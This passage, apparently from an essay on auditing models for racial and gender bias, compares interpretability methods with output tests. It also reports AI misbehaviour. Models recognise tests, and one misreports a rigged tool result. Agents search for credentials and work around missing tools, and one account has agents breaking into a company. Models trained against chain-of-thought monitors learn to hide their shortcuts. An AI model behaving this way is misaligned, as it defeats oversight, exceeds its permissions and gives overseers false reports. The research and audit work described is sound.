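The public labels for the latents were based on general text, and some were misleading when applied to clinical notes. One latent was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and tracked blood vessels and dialysis. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write a new label for each latent from ten clinical passages that activated it strongly and ten that did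 not activate it.

They also read the passages that most strongly activated the latent for Black patients. Some stated the patient's race, and others mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the latent also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police.

To test whether the latent affected the output, they gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering the latent upwards raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Steering latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. The comparison is imperfect because the latents for white patients came from later layers. The only candidates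 in the middle layer responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

The models had to begin each answer by stating the patient's race, and after steering they usually wrote that the patient was Black. They then had to explain their reasoning, and none of the explanations mentioned race. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the reason for the change.

Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other summaries to choose a steering strength that would give a high share of "yes" answers without a loss of fluency. The figures of 0.51 and 0.80 are evidence that the latent can change the answer, but they don't measure how often it does. Because the strength was chosen this way, they are closer to the latent's maximum effect than to its influence on an ordinary note.

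### From invented patients to real notes

Ablation gave a clearer result when the models had to invent a patient. For each condition, Ahsan and Wallace had the models write 500 short patient descriptions that included the patient's race. They compared setting the latent to zero with adding a request to the prompt to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

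| Condition | Model | No change | With the request | With the latent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |

The latent clearly influenced these descriptions, and ablating it worked better than the request. Inventing a patient is an artificial task, though, so Ahsan and Wallace then used real notes. They made two copies of each note, one describing the patient as African-American and the other as white, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of the same three conditions. In a further task, they gave the model written medical cases and asked whether to give the patient pain relief.

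They measured log p(yes) − log p(no) for each copy and subtracted the white patient's value from the Black patient's. They then ablated every latent they had identified as racial or ethnic, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

| Task | Model | Black minus white, before ablation | Fall in the yes–no difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
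| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

If a model gave a white patient a 50% chance of fibroids, a difference of 0.51 would mean it gave the Black patient a 62% chance. All five differences were statistically significant. On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

Ablation left the racial difference in the answers unchanged in three of the five tests and reduced it by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for blood pressure. Repeating the ablation across five layers did not help. Telling the model not to make assumptions about race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

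These results undermine the use of ablation to show that a model does not use race. Changing the race in the note changed the answer, so the models did use it, yet ablating all the latents for race left most of the difference. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks race may be more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. Some of it may also be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues report that this part accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in their own small model.

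### Patching gender and race

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, supports the idea that race is more dispersed than some other attributes. It examined OLMo-7B, another open model, which also exaggerated links between conditions and groups. When the model was asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

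The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the activations for "Male" into its processing of the request, at the last token of the condition's name. At normal strength, patching one layer did little, but at double strength or more it made every invented patient male and left the text about as fluent as before. Activations for "prostate" worked just as well, and they also changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 test sentences about jobs such as nursing, so the feature was not specific to medicine.

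Race was harder to change than gender. Without patching, 74% of invented patients with hepatitis B were Asian, and 69% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were Black. Patches in an early layer and around the middle of the network had some effect, but no single layer worked as well as the best one had for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. An auditor who tested one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the model used gender but made little use of race, because the information about race was spread across more layers.

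Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to measure bias in a more practical task. They gave the model 1,000 summaries for women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they first replaced words such as "she" with "patient". Patching in "female" produced 3.5 percentage points more "yes" answers than patching in "male", and "Black" produced 8.25 points more than "white", though the results varied considerably with the wording of the question. Stating the attribute in the text gave differences in the same direction, 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. This makes it less likely that the patches were only disrupting the model, but the larger patching effect for race could partly reflect the doubled strength of those patches.

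### Activations outside the normal range

Strong interventions can make a model behave in ways that it never would on real inputs. Suppose a node in the lender's network has an activation h that never exceeds 6 for real applicants, and a later node computes ReLU(h − 10). The later node is then zero for every real applicant. If an auditor steers h up to 15, the later node outputs 5 and may change the score. The auditor would then conclude that the model uses the feature, although this pathway has never affected anyone's application.

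Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even patching between two real inputs can produce activations that no real input produces. For example, the activations of two nodes, plotted as a point on a plane, might always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and matches no real input.

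Shifts of this kind have been found with three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate hidden pathways or change the model's behaviour in ways that only show up on other inputs.

Researchers often use strong interventions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) amplified nodes for race and ethnicity by factors of 5, 10 and 20. Researchers can check whether an intervention is realistic. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions changed the length of the activation vectors by no more than 10%, about as much as it varied naturally. Ahsan and Wallace checked only that steering left the text fluent, which does not rule out unusual activations. For the lender, the simplest precaution is to steer a feature only to values it has on real loan applications.

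### Backup pathways

Ablation can also make a feature look unused when the model does use it. Suppose two nodes carry the same information about race, and the network computes

score = h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

For an applicant in group A, both nodes are 1, so the score is 1 + ReLU(0) = 1. If the auditor sets h₁ to zero, the score is 0 + ReLU(1) = 1. If the auditor sets h₂ to zero, the score is 1 + ReLU(−1) = 1. Neither ablation alone changes the score, but setting both nodes to zero lowers it to 0.

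*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar process in language models, called self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. It distinguishes the total effect of an ablation, after the rest of the network has responded, from the direct effect on the output. In the example, the total effect of ablating h₁ is zero. If the auditor holds the ReLU term at its original value of 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the direct effect is a drop of 1.

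Auditors can look for backups by ablating features in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three. It is often easier to remove the attribute's whole direction, or to change the attribute in the input, as Ahsan and Wallace did. Changing the input works only when it states the attribute or the auditor can edit whatever implies it.

### Features that are idle today

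A feature can have no effect on the applicants in an audit and still affect others. Suppose a node g is 1 for people the network places in group A, and a later node computes ReLU(g + m − 1), where m is 1 for anyone who has missed a payment. If nobody in the audit sample has missed a payment, the later node is always 0, and ablating g changes no scores. Once the lender starts accepting applications from people who have missed payments, the later node is 1 for those in group A and 0 for those in group B.

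Elazar and colleagues found a mild version of this in BERT. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm when BERT could read the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were larger than those from removing random directions. The effects were small, but they appeared in the same model when only the inputs changed.

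Retraining could also cause a model to use a feature it had ignored. Lenders sometimes update a model by training only its last layer on recent loans. Glocker and colleagues predicted race from a network trained on photographs by training only a new last layer, so a new layer trained on loans could also give weight to a feature that the old one ignored. A lender that keeps an unused feature for race in its model would have to repeat the ablation after each update and whenever it starts lending to a different group of people.

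## The view that outputs decide, whatever the hidden layers contain

A lender that leaves an unused feature for race in its model has to keep checking that the feature remains unused. The lender could instead check only the model's decisions, since all an applicant receives is a loan or a refusal. Two networks that give every applicant the same answer treat people identically, even if only one has a node for race.

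### The case for testing outputs

The usual measures of fairness compare decisions, as do several legal tests. The fairness gap is a difference in average predictions and equalized odds is a condition on predictions, so neither depends on what the hidden layers contain. Output tests also avoid arguments over labels. Two auditors might label the node in the imaginary town differently, but they would measure the same approval rates.

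In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. They argue that an auditor can learn how the deployed system behaves only from the trained model, because the same data and design can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to choose inputs and see the outputs. The lender can then keep its weights and data secret. The auditor can reuse the test when the lender replaces its model, and can try applications that nobody has submitted yet.

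Cen and Alur accept that output tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But a provider that recognises an audit can change the system's answers, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name. Ahsan and Wallace did this when they changed only the patient's race in hospital notes. Suppose an auditor sends the lender's language model 1,000 letters twice, once with a name more common among white people and once with a name more common among Black people:

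| White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 600 |
| Reject | Reject | 340 |
| Approve | Reject | 40 |
| Reject | Approve | 20 |

The approval rates are 64% and 62%, a difference of 2 percentage points that comes entirely from the 60 pairs with different decisions. Its standard error is

√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0077

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the auditor had instead used letters from 1,000 unrelated applicants in each group and found the same approval rates, the interval would be −2.2 to 6.2 points. Pairing is more precise because the two letters in a pair have the same income, debts and everything else. Since a language model can answer the same letter differently on different occasions, the auditor should also submit some identical pairs to see how often the decisions differ by chance.

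The test also misses proxies because it holds everything else fixed. The lender's tabular network never receives a name, so both copies of an application in a paired test would get the same score, even though the node from the imaginary town is active much more often for group A. Names can also suggest age or social class. The result may depend on the prompt too, since some hiring bias in language models appears only when the prompt is realistic.

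### Estimating the fairness gap

To include the effect of proxies, the auditor can run real applications from both groups through the model and subtract one group's average prediction from the other's. The main difficulty is getting enough applications. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group B and 50% of group A. With 50 applications from each group, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.099

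which is about as large as the gap of 0.10. With 5,000 from each group it falls to 0.0099, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many applications.

Choosing queries carefully can reduce the number an auditor needs. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small language models to roughly reproduce the answers received so far. Training also pushes one model towards the largest gap that fits those answers and the other towards the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models' answers differ most, and takes the midpoint of their gaps as the estimate.

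They measured the difference between groups in AUC, not in average prediction. On online comments, using a model they had deliberately biased, they needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for sampling that only balanced the groups. On biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, they needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The advantage was much smaller when they allowed an error of 0.05, at 148 queries instead of 212. GPT-4.1-mini's true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

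### What access to hidden layers adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the neural network that the auditor trained to do the audit. At the lowest level of access, this network received only the model's prediction. The next level added the raw score behind the prediction, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

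The first task was to estimate the fairness gap. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 nodes. To produce a wide range of gaps, they had training minimise

prediction error + α × gap²

where a positive α penalises a gap and a negative α rewards one. The auditor's network learned from 1,155 of these classifiers, and they tested it on 253 others, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

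| Change | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| More access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| A larger auditor's network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More queries, for auditor's networks with at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |

Extra queries helped the auditor more than access to hidden layers did. Goyal and colleagues explain that the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

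This is good evidence that an auditor can measure a gap without seeing the hidden layers, but the classifiers were much simpler than most deployed models. Each had only five inputs, including the sensitive attribute. The lender's network has no column for race, so its auditor would have to get each applicant's group from somewhere else. A real auditor would also rarely have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. And the task was only to measure the gap, whereas hidden layers would be most useful for finding its cause.

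### False answers and lies

In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's network had to distinguish these false responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this test and chose substitute inputs for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

With predictions alone, the auditor's network had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it had. A bare "approve" could be the answer to almost any application. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer may have helped because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose. Even with full access, the average AUC was only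 about 0.69.

A less careful developer would be easier to catch. In a separate trial, the substitute was simply the nearest input with the opposite prediction. These inputs were usually close to the model's cut-off, so the raw score alone was enough to identify nearly all the false responses.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The auditor's network received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 example replies gave an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 replies without it.

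These gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on others, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intention. On one kind, the score was close to chance for two of the models. Training on more examples usually made detection of new kinds slightly worse. If the lender's language model gives a false reason for refusing a loan, a detector trained on instructed lies could easily miss it.

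### Comparing groups without revealing predictions

Two methods published in 2026 use only outputs but make it harder for a provider to hide a gap between groups. In Ajarra and Basu (2026), *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor submits data on one person from each group, and the provider returns only the differences between their predictions. Despite the name, bias probes do not read activations.

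With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the answer is +1, 0 or −1. The auditor cannot tell from a 0 whether the model approved both people or neither, which protects the provider's model from copying. The auditor can still calculate the fairness gap, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, however the auditor matches the people. With four groups, each query gives six comparisons, and the auditor reports the largest gap between any two groups.

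To save queries, the auditor keeps a set of candidate patterns that fit the answers so far and submits a query only if the candidates predict different answers to it. The results also show where the gap is largest. On COMPAS, it was larger for people not recorded as Caucasian who had several prior arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn that such patterns are not causal effects.

To guard against false answers, the auditor submits several similar queries and takes the most common answer. This works if the probability β that each answer is misleading is below one half. The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2β)², so if β rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the auditor needs about 16 times as many.

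In a test on COMPAS, the provider could falsify each answer with a probability of 40%. This raised the error of the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021. A rival method, which first reconstructs the whole model, had an error of 0 when the provider was honest, but 0.074 when it falsified answers. A provider could also defeat the majority vote by falsifying most of its answers about one kind of applicant.

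### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

A provider that knows which applications an auditor will check can pass by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum as

changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

If the auditor checks 400 people, half from each group, hiding an excess gap of 0.01 takes only two changes. The paper cites a real case of similar behaviour, a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

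Their protocol hides the auditor's choice of applications:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of applications.
2. The provider records a prediction for every application and commits to the list cryptographically, so that it cannot change the list later.
3. The auditor reads a random part of the list through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which entries the auditor read.
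4. Some of these entries are check queries, for which the auditor already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from the provider's public service. A single mismatch reveals the manipulation.

The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where m is the number of changed answers out of n, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query.

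On COMPAS, the gap by race was 0.164, and Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of it. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, with 473 in the smaller group, the provider must change 39 answers (0.082 × 473, rounded up). Under the protocol, it must label 2,778 people, with 947 in the smaller group. The random part that the auditor reads may have a larger gap than the full list, so the provider's safest option is to remove the whole gap. That takes 156 changes (0.164 × 947, rounded up), which is twice as large a share of its answers as in the ordinary audit.

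| Dataset and attribute | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, new protocol | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (social media posts), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chances of detection are for an audit with 50 check queries. On the credit card data, which are the closest to the imaginary lender's, the auditor would miss the manipulation almost two-thirds of the time. Detection is hardest on HateDay, where the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data. Godinot and colleagues calculated all these figures from their formulas and did not test the protocol on a real provider.

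### What output tests can miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that a model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test. Suppose a feature changes the decision for one applicant in 1,000. A random sample of 500 applicants has a 61% chance of including none of the people affected. An output test could likewise miss the node that matters only for people with missed payments.

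Output tests also give little information about causes. In the three-node network, an output test would reveal the gap but not that node 2 accounts for most of it. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the tests can correct the tested answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. They argue for access to weights and activations, and suggest that auditors could run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, which would partly address the worry about trade secrets.

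The best defence of this view is that auditors must still check the outputs to confirm any cause they find inside the model. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, needed their paired notes to discover that ablating the latents for race left most of the bias in place.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur call output access a minimum and accept that some audits need more, while Casper and colleagues still consider querying a model useful. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators set access, data and computing power together, according to what the audit is meant to find. Auditors do not always get even output access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days to investigate and could not query the main model involved.

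An auditor with full access to the lender's model can combine the two approaches. After finding the node that matters only for people with missed payments, the auditor can write applications that activate it and check whether the decisions differ between the groups.

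## The view that features should be kept, recorded and watched

An auditor can use a feature to choose test cases only if the feature is still in the model. Some developers therefore leave most features in place, record what each one seems to track, and monitor its activations. They treat a feature as evidence about the model and its training data. Deleting the feature destroys that evidence and may not fix any underlying fault.

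### The case for keeping features

When the factory closed in the imaginary town, the node for people in the north with an employment gap became active for many more members of group A. A lender that had kept and monitored the node could have noticed the change in the first month's applications, long before new defaults appeared in its repayment records. If the lender had removed the node but kept its inputs, other nodes could have responded to the closure with nobody watching them.

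Concept erasure can similarly hide information from an auditor. After LEACE, an auditor's linear probe for race would detect nothing, although the model's later layers might still be able to extract the information. Keeping an unedited copy of the model for audits would not help much, because the copy's activations do not show what the edited model computes.

Some features that track sensitive traits have legitimate uses, especially in medicine. The World Health Organization's usual cut-offs for anaemia are 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood for men and 12 for women who are not pregnant. A man and a non-pregnant woman who both measure 12.5 should therefore get different results, and a model that could not represent sex would get one of them wrong. Ancestry can matter too, for example in deciding whom to test for the sickle-cell gene.

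This argument needs checking for each task. In the chest X-ray study, removing sex from the activations barely affected diagnosis, so the model relied on it very little for that task. One feature can also have both good and bad uses. The latent for Black patients in hospital notes, for example, responded to medically relevant conditions as well as to incarceration.

### What a feature revealed about Claude's training data

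Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of a feature serving as evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations on these prompts. The idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language appeared repeatedly in the descriptions.

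In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted language mentions in the descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

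The model seemed so heavily focused on the user's native language that the researchers suspected faulty training data. They searched and found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with the original foreign-language reply. Predicting such a reply requires inferring from English text which language the writer first used, so training on these examples would encourage the model to use small clues to a person's native language.

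Erasing this feature would have been the wrong repair, though an auditor who found it might have recommended doing so because native language can be a proxy for national origin. The model needs to represent languages to answer a Russian message in Russian, and erasing the feature would have left the faulty examples in the training data. The match between the descriptions and the data is strong evidence for this explanation, though retraining without the faulty examples would be a firmer test.

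In the same audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could easily have passed for lying. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE latents gave the same result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Testing only the output would have revealed the false report but not this explanation.

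### Suspicion of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually check for this recognition by reading the model's output, but Opus 4.6's activations often showed signs of suspicion that did not appear in its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by taking 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and having a language model judge whether the NLA's description of each token referred to a test. They flagged a conversation if at least one description did. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions such as deleting important files. The rate was below 1%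 in real conversations on claude.ai. The method flagged two of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

These rates are useful for comparing settings, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of conversations would contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long.

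Two results give better evidence that the measure reflects something real. Steering the model towards or away from a direction that represents being tested changed the rate as expected. When the researchers made the prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each one.

Anthropic also suppressed the directions that represent being tested and repeated its safety tests. Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to help with misuse, according to a passage from its system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, which would mean the ordinary results were too favourable. Or, as the card suggests, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, even in real use. Deleting the directions permanently would then make the model less safe. In either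 case, the auditors could run the experiment only because the directions had not been deleted.

### How system cards record features

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about how it tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has sections on the language switching, on suspicion of being tested, and on what happened when researchers suppressed that suspicion. Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview also describes routine monitoring of features during training:

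1. An automated system writes pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress or reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). Researchers use the pairs to find SAE latents for each concept, and add others that they noticed in earlier investigations.
2. They periodically sample transcripts from training and record each latent's highest activation.
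3. They flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discard groups in which a latent was active for a dull reason, for instance because the model was writing fiction about deception.
5. They read the most worrying groups themselves.

The sorting is necessary because a top-1% rule produces many flags. If an auditor watched 50 unrelated latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the limit on at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

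One of the transcripts the researchers found resembles the language case. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame was active while it considered this. The solution worked, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The researchers had used a latent with an alarming label to find a fault in the exercise.

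A latent's alarming label is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer removed it. In one transcript, a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active while Mythos Preview searched for passwords and other credentials that nobody had given it. Turning this latent up made the model more likely to stop and refuse. Turning it down also reduced the searching, but the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, turning such a latent up moderately made bad behaviour more common, and turning it up further led to refusals. Anthropic thinks these latents represent both the action and its wrongness.

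Anthropic also found that a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a record made for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

Outsiders can use these records. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, maps the warning signs in the Mythos Preview card onto its own framework for monitoring loss of control. But the developer chooses what goes into a system card. This one presents a few flagged transcripts "out of many more", too few for an outsider to estimate how common each problem was. The concepts it names concern safety, so a lender that copied the method would need its own list, starting with race, sex and age.

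### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Customers of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, sometimes type names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses into messages to its AI agents. Rakuten uses features in a working product to filter these out before processing the messages further. The interpretability company Goodfire developed the system with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

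A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE turns the small model's activations into about 32,000 latents, and a probe uses them to classify every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. To protect customers' privacy, the developers trained the probe only on invented messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese.

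| Comparison | Result for the SAE probe |
|---|---|
| Asking the same small model to find personal data | F1 of 96%, against 51% |
| Asking GPT-5 Mini | Similar accuracy at about a tenth of the cost |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar accuracy at about 1/500 of the cost |
| Probes on ordinary activations | Found more of the personal data in real messages |
| A smaller model trained specially for the task | Found as many items exactly, but fewer when partial matches counted |

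The first row is the most relevant to auditors because the small model's activations contained information about personal data that its written answers did not reliably give. The last row weakens the case for SAEs, since a specially trained model did as well or better. Goodfire replies that adding another probe to a running model costs very little, whereas a specially trained model needs more training for each new task.

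Goodfire sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in these results. The cost comparison also uses models from 2025. Still, Rakuten deployed the probes, which is some evidence that they were useful.

The example is a stronger argument for keeping features in a monitor than in a model that makes decisions about people. Rakuten's small model only selects which words to filter out, and a feature for personal names is valuable for that. In a lender's model, the same feature could help infer an applicant's ethnicity.

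### Training against a signal

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues that a developer should train a model on the result it wants and never on the method it uses to detect misbehaviour, since the model may learn to defeat the method and keep misbehaving. By this argument, a developer who can detect a bad feature should not penalise the model during training whenever that feature is active.

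The best evidence comes from the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that penalising bad intentions in this reasoning helped when training pressure was low. Under stronger pressure, models learned to hide their intentions and still misbehaved.

Google later saw something similar by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts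 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

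The penalty applied to text, not activations, so this bears on hidden features only by analogy, but the same thing could happen inside a network. Suppose the lender penalises the activation of a ReLU node that tracks race. Training could make the activation ten times smaller and the node's outgoing weights ten times larger, which would cut the penalty by 90% without changing any applicant's score. An alert set to a fixed level of activation would stop going off, although the node affected scores as much as before. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach has the same worry that if developers reward a model for activations with harmless NLA descriptions, the descriptions will become less useful for audits.

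For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the latents had revealed, but it never used the latents' activations as a direct training signal. FICO's procedure separates inspection from training less clearly, because it retrains the network until every node passes the test. The test then no longer provides independent evidence about the final network, so an auditor would need another test that was not used in the retraining.

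### A recorded harm is still a harm

The main objection to this view is that watching a feature does not help the people it affects. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month from each group, and the node from the imaginary town causes it to wrongly refuse a loan to one in twenty of the applicants the node is active for. That is 21 people a month in group A (1,000 × 0.42 × 0.05) and three in group B. If the lender watches the node for six months before deciding what to do, it will wrongly refuse loans to 126 people in group A during that time.

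Monitoring can prevent harm only if a person or an automatic control acts on what it finds. Anthropic's records show that latents for security risks were active while an early version of Mythos Preview searched for credentials during real work inside the company, and the model kept searching.

The lender can sometimes stop the harm and keep the evidence by setting the node's outgoing weights to zero. The node then no longer affects the score, but the auditor can still read its activation. However, this reduces accuracy as much as deleting the node would, and other nodes may carry the same information.

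Defenders of keeping an active feature therefore attach conditions. The first is that a named person owns the feature and has the authority to disable it. If no one owns it, an alert may reach several teams without any of them acting.

The second condition is a threshold, which the lender should set before it sees the results. The share of applicants for whom the node is active is 36 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, and with 1,000 applicants from each group, this difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the lender checks monthly, a threshold of 39 points would cause at least one false alarm in about 40% of years. A threshold of 42 would do so in fewer than 1% of years, and it would still almost certainly detect the factory closure in the first month, because the closure raises the difference to 50 points.

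But this threshold detects only change. If the difference stays at 36 points, the alert will probably never go off, however unfair that difference may be. So the lender also needs a review date, by which the owner must justify keeping the feature or disable it. The date should be late enough for repayment records to show whether the node predicts default equally well in both groups, but the review should happen sooner if the lender retrains the model.

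## Whether the features found, and their labels, are real

When a lender records that a node tracks employment gaps in the north, it assumes the next auditor will find the same node and agree about what it tracks. An engineer who removes a feature makes the same assumptions. A large part of the appeal of judging a model only by its outputs is that it requires neither assumption.

The node in the lender's small network certainly exists, since it helps compute the score, so only its label can be wrong. An SAE latent is less certain to be a real feature of the audited model, because it belongs to a second network that the auditor trained, and another training run might not have produced it.

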